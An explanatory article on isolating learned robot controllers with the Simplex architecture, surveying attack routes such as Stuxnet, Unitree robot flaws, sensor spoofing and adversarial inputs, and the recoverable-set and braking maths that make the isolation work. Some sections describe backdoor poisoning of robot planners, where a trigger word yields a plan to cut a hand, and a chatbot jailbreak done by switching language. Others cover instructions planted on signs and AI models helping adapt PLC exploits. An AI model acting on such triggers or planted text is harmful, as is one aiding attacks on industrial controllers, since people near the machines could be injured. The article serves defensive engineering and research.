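# Isolating learned controllers from malware and malfunction in physical machines

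## Why separate a learned controller from the parts that keep a machine safe?

A learned controller is a program that chooses a machine's physical actions with a trained model, usually a neural network. Robots, drones, road vehicles and industrial plants increasingly use them. A learned controller can choose badly, and malware can get into the software around it. Engineers therefore often run it in its own compartment and have simpler, trusted software check or replace its commands before they reach the motors. Designs that do this while the machine operates are called runtime assurance. The best known is the Simplex architecture, which combines an untrusted controller, a simple controller that can take over from it, and a monitor that switches between the two.

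### The control loop of a small robot

The Scout Mini is a small wheeled robot with a top speed of about 3 metres per second. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) had one drive itself along about 20 metres of laboratory corridor, round two corners and past a few obstacles.

The rover repeats the same steps ten times a second. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, scans the surroundings. A program discards the points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances: straight ahead, 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right. These distances are the state estimate, the software's picture of the rover's situation. The controller turns the estimate into a command, in this case a forward speed and a turning rate, and the motors (the actuators) carry it out. The rover's movement then changes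 what the lidar measures in the next scan.

The period is the time from one round to the next, here 100 milliseconds. The deadline is the latest a command can arrive and still count as on time, and on this rover it equals the period. At top speed the rover covers 30 centimetres in one period, so a command that arrives one period late suits the rover's position 30 centimetres back. Delays can also affect stability. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of resilience in computer-controlled machines, points out that a controller proved stable at one sampling rate may no longer be stable when the operating system overruns and delays it.

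Bulusu writes the loop as three equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state of the machine in round $k$, which for the rover is its position and heading. The function $f$ describes the physics that determine the next state from the current state, the command $u_k$ and disturbances $w_k$ such as a slippery floor. The sensors produce a measurement $y_k$ that includes some noise $v_k$. The controller $\pi$ receives only the estimate $\hat{x}_k$ and a goal $r_k$, not the true state.

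### What a learned controller adds, and why tests and proofs do not settle its safety

In a classical design, an engineer derives $\pi$ from a model of the physics. On the rover, $\pi$ is a neural network with three inputs, two layers of 100 artificial neurons, two outputs and about 10,700 adjustable numbers in total. Nesti and colleagues trained it by trial and error in simulated corridors, without writing a rule for avoiding the walls. The network received points for forward progress, a bonus of 300 for reaching the end and a penalty of 100 for a collision.

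Learned controllers are appealing because they perform well. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites legged robots that run and recover from falls using policies learned in simulation, and learned controllers that have beaten human champions at drone racing. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot arm movements.

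Such models do well on standard tests, but their scores drop steeply when conditions change. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven of them on 40 simulated handling tasks, first under clean conditions and then with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, for 13,200 disturbed trials per model. The models completed 79 to 97% of the clean trials and 40 to 63% of the disturbed ones. Two models that both scored 95% on the clean trials differed by almost eight percentage points on the disturbed ones. One model coped with rephrased instructions but failed nearly every trial in which the instruction contained distracting text. The researchers chose the mix of disturbances, so these figures do not predict how often a working robot would fail, and failing a task does not necessarily endanger anyone. But nobody could have predicted the size of the drop, or its cause, from the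 clean score.

Proof would be better than testing, and for small networks it is often possible. A verification tool takes a network and a stated property, such as that every input in one range leads to an output in another, and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Their benchmarks show what size of network the tools are tested on. One on the stability of learned controllers uses a network of 275 parameters, and a well-known one on aircraft collision avoidance uses networks of 13,000, about the size of the rover's. For transformers, which vision-language-action models build on, the proposers had to cut the models down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The largest network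 in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the organisers pose eighteen separate questions about it.

Besides size, verification is difficult because someone has to state the property to be proved. For a controller that works from camera images, that means defining "a wall ahead" in terms of pixels. One benchmark, for an aircraft that taxis by camera, avoids this problem by putting an image-generating network in front of the controller, so that the inputs become the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The proof then covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real taxiway may look different. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while the running network rounds, so a borderline case can come out differently in operation.

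Even a perfect proof about the network would not cover the software that runs it. Nesti and colleagues note that the usual neural network frameworks are large and depend on many third-party libraries, and that their developers do not follow safety-critical programming practices. The researchers therefore assume that the learned controller is untrustworthy and design the rest of the machine around that assumption.

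### Faults, errors, failures and attacks

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which are synonyms in everyday language. Much of the field still follows the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

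Suppose the rover's lidar program has a fault that makes it record the way as clear when no laser pulse comes back from straight ahead. The fault stays dormant in an ordinary corridor, where some pulses always come back. It becomes active when the rover approaches a matt black door that reflects almost nothing, and the distance in memory is now an error. If the rover was about to turn left anyway, the next sweep overwrites the wrong distance and no failure occurs, but if it drives into the door, it has failed. (Bulusu uses the terms slightly differently and keeps "error" for a deviation in the state estimate.) Failures can also spread between parts, since a failure of the lidar program is an external fault for the controller. A part can fail in its timing as well as its content, so the right speed command delivered half a second late is a failure.

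Avižienis and colleagues include attacks in the same scheme, as malicious faults that come from outside the system. An attack generally needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets it do harm. It then follows the same path as an accidental fault. Bulusu's survey lists the origins and effects of disturbances in separate columns because wear, noise and intruders can all cause a wrong value or a delay. The motors respond the same way to a command to drive forward at 3 metres per second whether a faulty memory chip or an intruder produced it.

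Attacks differ from accidents because an attacker can choose when to send a dangerous command. Suppose a random glitch produces a full-speed command in one period out of a million, and the rover is close enough to a wall for this to be dangerous in one period out of a hundred. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in a hundred million periods, or about every 2,800 hours of driving. An intruder who can issue the same command can wait until the rover is near a wall. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of learned control in mobile radio networks, makes the general point that engineers can use the rate of random errors to calculate a bound on the risk, but an adversary has no such rate. Independence is a strong assumption even for accidents, because some faults, like the one with the black door, appear only when something is in the way.

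### Protecting the controller and protecting the machine

"Securing the AI" of a robot can mean protecting the learned controller from outsiders by signing the model file, encrypting the radio link, controlling who may log in, and keeping poisoned examples out of the training data. It can also mean protecting the machine and the people near it from a learned controller that has been compromised or is simply wrong.

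Al-Eryani found that the security specifications for open mobile networks protect only the model. They cover model integrity and confidentiality, poisoned training data and access rights, but they don't test whether a command suits the network's current state. An authorised application can still send authorised commands after an attacker takes it over, and a model can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. On the rover, checking the signature on the neural network's file would not solve the problem with the black door.

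Containment has limits too. A rover may stop short of every wall while an intruder watches through its camera or keeps it from doing useful work. A machine normally needs both containment and protection against intruders, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

For containment, Nesti and colleagues divide the rover's computer into two compartments. A hypervisor, software that splits one computer into several virtual ones, keeps them apart. One compartment, the rich domain, holds the learned controller, a full Linux system, the camera and the internet connection. The other, the safe domain, holds the lidar, the connection to the motors, a safety monitor and a safe controller, also called the fallback. The learned controller receives the three distances and returns a speed and a turning rate. Depending on the distance to the nearest obstacle, the safety monitor either lets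 that command go to the motors or has the safe controller limit the speed or stop the rover.

Separating the two makes the machine safer only if two conditions hold. The learned controller must have no route to the motors that avoids the check (the no-bypass condition), and the check must be independent of the choice it checks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, stresses this independence because the planner and its model may share the same error. If the rover's monitor took its distances from the learned controller, it would miss any wall that the controller had missed.

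### Safe states and recoverable states

The safety monitor needs a definition of safety that it can evaluate ten times a second and that lets it act before a collision. The safe set, which contains all acceptable physical states, is not enough by itself. For the rover, these are the states in which it is not touching anything, so a monitor that waited for the rover to leave the set would act only at the moment of impact.

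What the monitor needs is the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the safe controller can keep the machine inside the safe set. For a rover heading straight for a wall, the condition is roughly

$$g > s\,t + \frac{s^2}{2a}$$

where $g$ is the gap to the wall, $s$ the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration. Take a reaction time of one period and, for illustration, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second the rover needs 35 centimetres to stop, and at 3 metres per second it needs 2.55 metres. A rover one metre from the wall is therefore recoverable at the lower speed. At the higher speed it has touched nothing, so its state is safe, and no use of the brakes will prevent the collision. On the real rover the wheels slid on the corridor floor, and Nesti and colleagues set their speed limits by experiment.

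Al-Eryani says applied work often confuses the safe set with the recoverable set. The recoverable set can never be larger than the safe set, and it is usually smaller because the fallback has limited power and the machine has momentum. The two sets coincide when the fallback is strong enough to hold the machine at the edge of the safe set. In Al-Eryani's model of a radio network, a deviation in load grows by a factor $\rho$ in each step if nothing counters it, and overload begins at a deviation of 1. To hold the load at that edge, the fallback must be able to remove at least $\rho - 1$ per step, which is 0.08 when $\rho = 1.08$. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller, since otherwise it could not undo the learned controller's actions.

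The recoverable set therefore depends on the fallback, and better brakes enlarge it. It cannot grow beyond the largest set of states within which some controller could keep the machine safe. Different fields found this limit separately, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) lists their names for it: maximal controlled invariant set, viability kernel, and winning region. In practice, engineers work with a much smaller set, because they can use only the states from which they have shown that the fallback succeeds. Berrueta and colleagues build this into their definition, calling a state recoverable only if there is a certificate that switching to the trusted mode brings the robot back safely. The learned controller then needs no certificate. They tested the idea on a full-size racing car in the rain, where the uncertified controller drove the car to the limit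 of its grip.

### What still has to be trusted

If the learned controller needs no guarantee, a stronger one is needed for the other parts, which security engineers call the trusted computing base. NIST, the US standards institute, defines this in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that enforce a computer system's security policy. The term comes from evaluation criteria of the US Department of Defense. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), those criteria required the component that enforces the rules to resist tampering, prevent the programs it controls from bypassing it, and be small enough to examine completely.

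A separate compartment helps most in meeting the demand for smallness. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser, who works on operating systems for critical uses, estimates that it has thousands of bugs, using a rule of thumb of one to three per thousand lines. The core of seL4, an operating system built for isolation, has about 12,000 lines of C, according to *The seL4 microkernel*, a page by its developers, Trustworthy Systems. By the same rule, a program of that size would have about 12 to 36 bugs, few enough that the developers could then prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

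Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and the rover still requires a good deal of it. To avoid collisions, its designers depend on the processor, the hypervisor, the monitor, the safe controller, the motors and the lidar, though no longer on the neural network, the camera or the internet connection. They also depend on the software in the rover's safe domain, which includes a stripped-down version of Linux and a standard robotics package that Nesti and colleagues say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. In a companion experiment that balanced a pendulum, the same team used a small real-time operating system in the safe domain instead, which reduces the amount of software that has to be trusted. The sensor has to be trusted whichever operating system is used. If the lidar reports an open corridor where there is a wall, the rover will hit the wall even if every program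 in the safe domain works as designed.

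## How do malware, false inputs and faults reach a learned controller?

An intruder or a fault can corrupt any of the four terms in the rover's control equation, $u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$. A spoofed sensor changes the estimate $\hat{x}_k$, a forged instruction changes the goal $r_k$, and a tampered model file changes the controller $\pi$. Malware on the rover's computer can replace the command $u_k$ on its way to the motors without changing the other three.

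Robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, have more entry points for attacks than the rover. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, count twelve, from the model's supply chain to the software that executes movements. They sort attacks by the first boundary the attacker crosses, because different routes can end in the same wrong movement. If someone puts up a sign with an instruction on it and the robot's model follows the instruction, the attack entered through the surroundings. The camera captured the text correctly, so a better camera would not help. If the attacker instead uses a light to distort the image, the attack entered through the sensor.

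The 58 records of attack research that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026 deal mostly with perception and with the interface that turns a model's output into actions. Far fewer cover networking and internal messages. Liu and colleagues warn that such counts measure what researchers study rather than what happens in use, and most of the flaws recently found in robots on sale are in networking and internal messages.

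### Stuxnet

The best-known malware to alter a controller is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012), which presents an early Simplex design meant to withstand malware, describes how Stuxnet attacked a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates motors, pumps and valves. The worm apparently arrived on a USB stick and infected the Windows computers that communicated with the PLC. It could then monitor the blocks of program code passing between computer and PLC, replace some with its own, and hide the replacement from the engineers.

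The PLC set the frequency at which a group of motors ran. One motor normally ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz. According to Mohan and colleagues, the altered code set it to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, and repeated the sequence several times, while the operators' information showed everything working correctly. The 1,604 Hz figure may be a misprint, since Symantec's analysis of the worm gives 1,064 Hz. The worm may have been present for months before anyone detected it.

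Stuxnet attacked conventional code, so making a controller analysable does not protect it if an intruder can replace it. The operators could not check the motors independently, because their information came through the infected equipment. A separate device that measured the motor's speed and blocked anything above 1,210 Hz would have stopped the first step, provided the same Windows computers could not reprogram it. The 2 Hz step is harder to block, because a motor passes through low frequencies whenever it starts or stops.

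Mohan and colleagues also describe an attack that passed for a malfunction. A former employee used stolen radio equipment to send commands to sewage stations in an Australian town. Alarms did not reach the central computer, and the incidents looked like unintentional faults until a long analysis revealed that a person was causing them.

### Wireless links and cloud accounts

A modern robot is much easier to reach than a PLC of Stuxnet's time. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) is a security analysis of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that universities and hobbyists buy. The analysis covered a real robot, its phone app and its cloud service, and found ten vulnerabilities. Five were in the wireless set-up and network access, four in the higher-level software and accounts, and one in a hardware port.

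Only one of the ten weaknesses was in the AI model. The robot's conversation module refused inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and role play. Huang and colleagues argue that the same weakness could lead to unsafe movement where speech controls the robot, but they demonstrated only unsafe speech.

The other flaws were more ordinary. Every Go2 used the same encryption key for its wireless set-up, and the phone app contained that key, so anyone who extracted it could read and forge set-up messages for all of them. A remote login had the same default password on every robot, and owners did not have to change it. Anyone who logged in this way had full access to the Linux system and could alter the control programs or switch off safety functions. Motion commands carried no proof of who had sent them. Huang and colleagues' recommendations include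 isolating the parts that drive the motors from the parts that users interact with.

Unitree's G1 humanoid robot had a comparable problem. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two separate ways to take full control of the research version's "locomotion PC" (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). An attacker could start one of them from Bluetooth range without pairing. It required the robot's secret key, but Unitree's cloud service gave that key to any account holder without checking who owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could exploit a programming error in the Wi-Fi set-up to run their own code.

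Laflamme showed this on real hardware. He also used two G1s in one room to test whether an infected robot could infect the other. Unitree closed the gap in its cloud service in July, which breaks that attack chain. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

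The locomotion PC controls the robot's movement and also processed the wireless set-up messages, so an attacker who broke into the Wi-Fi code could also control the legs. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the internet connection is in the rich domain and the motor connection is in the safe domain. A similar break-in would give an attacker control of the neural network and camera but no direct route to the motors.

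Cloud services and shared software also let one flaw reach many machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, reports that one flaw in Wi-Fi set-up affected four Unitree models because they shared firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums that let someone use one vacuum's digital certificate to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found it bought two vacuums and took over only the second, but in 24 hours he saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one region. The manufacturer fixed the flaw on its own servers in July 2026.

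Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first figures from a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, which a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched on 2 December 2026. Of the 1,134 flaws assessed, an attacker could use 897 over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 needed neither a login nor any action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. Published flaws are a biased sample, because researchers study the robots they can afford and the parts they know how to test, so the figures don't show how likely a given robot is to be attacked.

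### Updates

In 2012, Mohan and colleagues could still assume that trusted engineers updated safety-critical controllers rarely and only on site, but this no longer holds for many machines. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, includes over-the-air updates, cloud training and remote diagnostics in the standard architecture of both.

An update can replace the learned controller, the operating system or both. If an attacker controls the update service or the key that signs its files, the machine will install malware as it would a legitimate update. An attacker with physical access can also install malware. Anyone could connect to the Go2 by USB and, without a password, copy its complete system software and write back a modified version. Huang and colleagues point out that the owner would then have no way to verify what the robot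 was running.

If one update channel can write to both the rich and the safe domain, an attacker who takes over the channel can take control of both the monitor and the neural network. Disabling updates would leave known flaws unpatched, so designers usually need a separate and stricter update procedure for the safe domain.

### The operating system, its libraries and internal messages

The network connection leads to a general-purpose operating system with many libraries for running neural networks. Malware that gains full rights on that system can swap the neural network's weights, change its inputs or ignore its outputs without understanding how it works. Malware can also enter through the model file, because some file formats hold program code as well as weights, and a library that opens such a file may run the code.

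The programs on a robot exchange measurements and commands as messages, often through common middleware such as ROS, the Robot Operating System. Designers have often trusted everything on this internal network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes the second G1 flaw, a bridge that connected the internal messages to the outside network without requiring a login. An intruder nearby on the network could send control messages as though they came from the robot's own software.

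Cars have had the same weakness. Mohan and colleagues cite researchers at the University of Washington who could get into almost any electronic control unit of a modern car and then disable the brakes, stop the engine or brake individual wheels while the driver's controls had no effect. The car's internal network had only rudimentary protection, and the researchers' commands were correctly formatted.

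The no-bypass condition is easiest to break here. If any unit in a car can send commands to the brakes, a safety monitor placed after the learned controller would check all of that controller's commands but miss any that an intruder sends from the entertainment system.

### False measurements and adversarial inputs

An attacker can also change what the sensors receive without compromising the computer. For example, Feng and colleagues write that false laser returns can impair a lidar's detection of obstacles, and that false satellite signals can corrupt a vehicle's position estimate.

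Learned controllers have a further weakness to inputs that are almost right. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly, in a carefully chosen way, so that a network gives a wrong output. The reason small changes suffice is easiest to see in a network with a single layer, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the attacker may change every input by at most $\varepsilon$, the output can move by as much as

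$$\Delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

which happens when each change has the same sign as its weight. Take an image of 10,000 pixels, weights with an average size of 0.01, and changes of 1% of the brightness range ($\varepsilon = 0.01$). Each pixel moves the output by only 0.0001 on average, but together they move it by 1. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out. Deeper networks are not linear, but over small changes many of them behave nearly as if they were. The rover's network has only three inputs, so there are far fewer small changes to add up.

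In the physical world, an attacker has to alter the controller's input with a sticker, a projected light or a sound. Liu and colleagues note that the alteration must keep working when distance, viewing angle and lighting change, and when objects get in the way. A pattern that fools a network in one photograph may therefore fail as the robot drives past. The control loop can also help the attacker, because a small steering error changes the next camera image, and the errors can build up over many cycles.

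False input can also arrive as text. Robots that follow written or spoken instructions may also read signs, web pages, stored memories and messages from other robots. Liu and colleagues argue that such information gains physical authority once it enters the control loop. An attacker who can write text that the model relies on can therefore influence the robot's actions without breaking into the motor controller.

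### Hidden triggers in trained weights

An adversarial input exploits a network that nobody has tampered with. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a weakness that an attacker trains into the weights. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain word, object or pattern appears in its input.

*MuTRAP*, by Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University (2025), tested this on robot planners, language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. The paper was first posted in April 2025 and was accepted by the 2026 IROS robotics conference. It assumes that the language model runs on a central server and that the attacker can't touch the model. Each robot adds a short sequence of trained numbers, called a soft prompt, to every request to adapt the model to its own job. The attacker poisons only the data used to train this soft prompt. In most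 experiments, a tenth of the training examples contained a trigger and a harmful plan.

The results come from three kinds of test, which support different conclusions:

- **Plans on paper.** With a trigger in the request, seven language models of up to about 8 billion parameters scored 97 to 100% on producing the planted harmful steps. Without one, they scored at least 99.4% on avoiding them.
- **Simulation.** Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six household tasks in a simulated home, using requests without a trigger. Poisoned planners completed about as many tasks as clean ones, for instance 71% against 69% with one model. These trials measured how well the attack hides, and not how often it does harm.
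- **Hardware.** They asked a real robot arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The resulting plan put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a knife and cut a hand. The knife and the hand were toys. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but gives no success rate.

An attacker also has to get the trigger word into the request, which may be difficult without access to the robot's instructions. But ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss the backdoor if the triggers were chosen by the group's optimisation method, because random other words then set off the harmful plan 2.5% of the time. With ten triggers chosen by hand, they did so up to 72% of the time, which a tester would soon notice.

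A monitor that checks only speed and distance might not help against such a plan either. Moving a knife slowly across a cutting board is within a robot arm's normal limits and is dangerous only if a person's hand is in the way. Stopping it requires either a safe set that accounts for the positions of people's hands or a check on the plan itself. *PROTEA*, from the Binghamton group (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), takes the second approach, using another language model to judge whether a plan is safe before the robot executes it. This check is useful, but the judge is hard to verify for the same reasons as the planner.

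### Bit flips in stored weights

An attacker can also change a controller's weights in memory after training. The effect of flipping a bit in a weight depends on the bit's position. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Many robots store weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory and time, which limits how much a flip can change a weight. Flipping the lowest bit turns 3 into 2, which probably nobody would notice, but flipping the top bit turns 3 into −125.

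Radiation and worn memory chips flip bits at random, which usually does little to a large network, but an attacker would choose which bits to flip. One known method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The program needs no permission to write to those rows. Rakin, one of the MuTRAP researchers, had earlier shown with two colleagues that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in an image classifier by flipping selected bits of its weights. Neither the Go2 study nor the G1 disclosure involved bit flips, so the practical importance of bit flips for robots is less certain than that of default passwords.

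Rowhammer acts on the memory hardware, below the software that separates the rich and safe domains. If the two domains share memory chips, a program in one may be able to flip bits in the other's memory, even though the hypervisor never gave it access.

### Why an authentic model can still issue a harmful command

A valid signature on a model file proves that the holder of a certain key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that $\pi$ was safe when it was signed. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the manufacturer will sign the hidden trigger together with the rest of the weights. The signature also does not cover bits that flip after the computer has checked the file and loaded it into memory.

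Even with perfect weights, the command depends on $\hat{x}_k$ and $r_k$. A network meant to drive fast in an open corridor is working as intended when it speeds up because of a false distance reading of ten metres. So is a delivery robot that follows an order from a stolen account. In both cases the command is dangerous even though the model is authentic and computes correctly.

### AI systems as attackers

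Finding and exploiting a flaw in an industrial controller used to require rare expertise. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems could do a good part of the work. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the consultancy Booz Allen had tested AI agents in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.) The agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They got from a break-in at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

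Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack from one model of PLC to another. The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI use, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, and people with considerable expertise had to steer the AI past dead ends. The AI got its code to run on the second PLC, but the process eventually left that PLC unusable, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. In a working plant, losing the controller would itself be a failure.

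Attackers outside the laboratory use these tools too. ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes a report by the industrial security company Dragos on an intruder who broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The intruder used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI for central parts of the operation and to identify and target an industrial system. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that US agencies including the FBI warned in August that attackers were using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens PLCs.

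Many attacks still need no such help. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has attacked PLCs in water systems, energy and government facilities. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains that the group uses the manufacturer's legitimate configuration software on controllers it can reach, without exploiting any flaw. Taking those controllers off the internet would protect them better than any defence aimed specifically at AI.

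AI also finds flaws in the parts that isolation depends on. In December 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., they also found more than a hundred bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the system's core. The Caliptra flaw has a fix, and the Linux developers are working on fixes for the bugs. Defenders benefit from such discoveries if they can install the fixes, which is slow in equipment that runs for decades.

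There is much less evidence on self-spreading malware in vehicles and drones. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* reported a security expert's warning that AI-driven worms could threaten both, but this is a forecast. Laflamme's test on two robots is better evidence that an infection can pass between machines. However, both robots were humanoids of the same model, and a test in one room cannot show how far a worm would spread in a mixed fleet.

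### What the separation does about each route

The table assumes a machine built like the rover, in which the motors accept commands only from the safe domain. "Limits" means the attacker can still cause bad commands, but the safety monitor keeps the machine within the safe set its designers defined.

| Route | What is corrupted | Effect of separating the rich and safe domains |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless link or cloud account | The goal, or commands sent to the learned controller | Limits |
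| Update to the rich domain | The learned controller or its operating system | Limits |
| Update to the safe domain | The monitor or the safe controller | Does nothing |
| Operating system and libraries of the rich domain | Any input, weight or command in that domain | Limits |
| Forged internal message sent straight to the motors | The command, after the learned controller | Blocks |
| Sensor that only the learned controller uses | The learned controller's estimate | Limits |
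| Sensor that the monitor also uses | The estimate in both domains | Does nothing |
| Hidden trigger or altered weights | The learned controller's behaviour | Limits, if the safe set covers the harm |
| Bit flips in the rich domain's memory | Weights or programs in that domain | Limits |
| Bit flips or chip flaws that reach the safe domain | The monitor, the safe controller or the hypervisor | Does nothing |

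## How can a simple controller keep a learned one within safe limits?

Engineers first developed the Simplex architecture to protect industrial plants from faulty software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product's yield and quality in a pilot plant with a small process change. The factory never adopted the change because the technician who had written the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

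The usual protection against computer failure was to run three copies of a program and use the output of the majority. This doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it, however good it is. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues therefore let the controllers differ, so that a simple, trusted one could take over from a faulty new one.

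Their design already included a form of the no-bypass condition. All communication between the new software and the rest of the system had to go through the trusted part, because otherwise the trusted part could not hold the new software in a safe state. A version with three computers was meant to withstand even deliberate sabotage, as long as the sabotage was confined to one computer. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films on computer chips, so that engineers could upgrade its controller without stopping the machine.

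The backup should be simple because simple programs are easier to get right. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, puts this into a formula for the chance that a program runs for a time $t$ without failing:

$$R(t) = e^{-kCt/E}$$

Here $C$ is the program's complexity, $E$ the effort spent developing it and $k$ a constant. A program that fails on average once in ten years has a 22% chance of running for 15 years without a failure. Three independent versions with a majority vote have only a 13% chance, because at least two of them have to survive. With one original and a backup a tenth as complex, the chance that at least one still works after 15 years is 89%. The 89% figure assumes that the two fail independently, that the switch between them never fails and that the backup gets as much development effort as the original, so the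 real gain is smaller.

Simplex does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so a neural network can replace the upgraded controller without any change to the reasoning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use foundation models. The safe controller does not have to do the learned controller's job, so a delivery robot's fallback can simply stop the robot.

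### The rule for accepting a command

In each period, a Simplex machine goes through four steps:

1. The safe domain reads its sensors and estimates the state $x_k$.
2. The learned controller proposes a command $u^L_k$.
3. The safety monitor predicts the state at the end of the period if the motors carry out that command.
4. If the predicted state is recoverable, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the safe controller's command $\beta(x_k)$ goes there instead.

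With $R$ for the recoverable set and $f$ for the physics of the machine, the rule is

$$u_k = \begin{cases} u^L_k & \text{if } f(x_k, u^L_k) \in R \\ \beta(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines $R$ by two properties. It contains no unsafe state, and from any state in $R$ the safe controller's command leads to another state in $R$. If the machine starts in $R$, an accepted command keeps it there because the monitor has checked the next state, and the safe controller's command keeps it there by definition. The same holds in every later period, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

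This argument holds whatever the source of $u^L_k$, so it also covers a learned controller that malware has taken over. But it requires the monitor to have the true state, $f$ to describe the real machine, and every step to finish on time. If disturbances such as a slippery floor can affect the machine, the predicted state must lie in $R$ for every disturbance the designers allow for.

Phan and colleagues also applied their design to a simulated insulin pump. The fallback there is weak because the safe controller can switch the pump off but cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. A state is therefore recoverable only if the patient's blood sugar will not fall dangerously low after the pump stops, so the monitor has to block an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

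### A braking calculation

For a robot that drives towards a wall, the recoverable states are those in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance. Take a robot with a top speed of 3 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 3 metres per second squared. Between a laser scan and the moment the brakes take hold, 0.2 seconds pass. At top speed the robot needs

$$s\,t + \frac{s^2}{2a} = 3 \times 0.2 + \frac{3^2}{2 \times 3} = 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 \text{ metres}$$

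Now suppose another program on the same computer interferes with the monitor and raises the delay to 0.4 seconds. The robot then travels 1.2 metres before it starts to brake and needs 2.7 metres in all to stop. If the monitor still uses the 2.1 metres calculated from the old delay, the brakes engage 0.9 metres from the wall and the robot hits it at about 1.9 metres per second, even though the rest of the monitor's calculation is correct.

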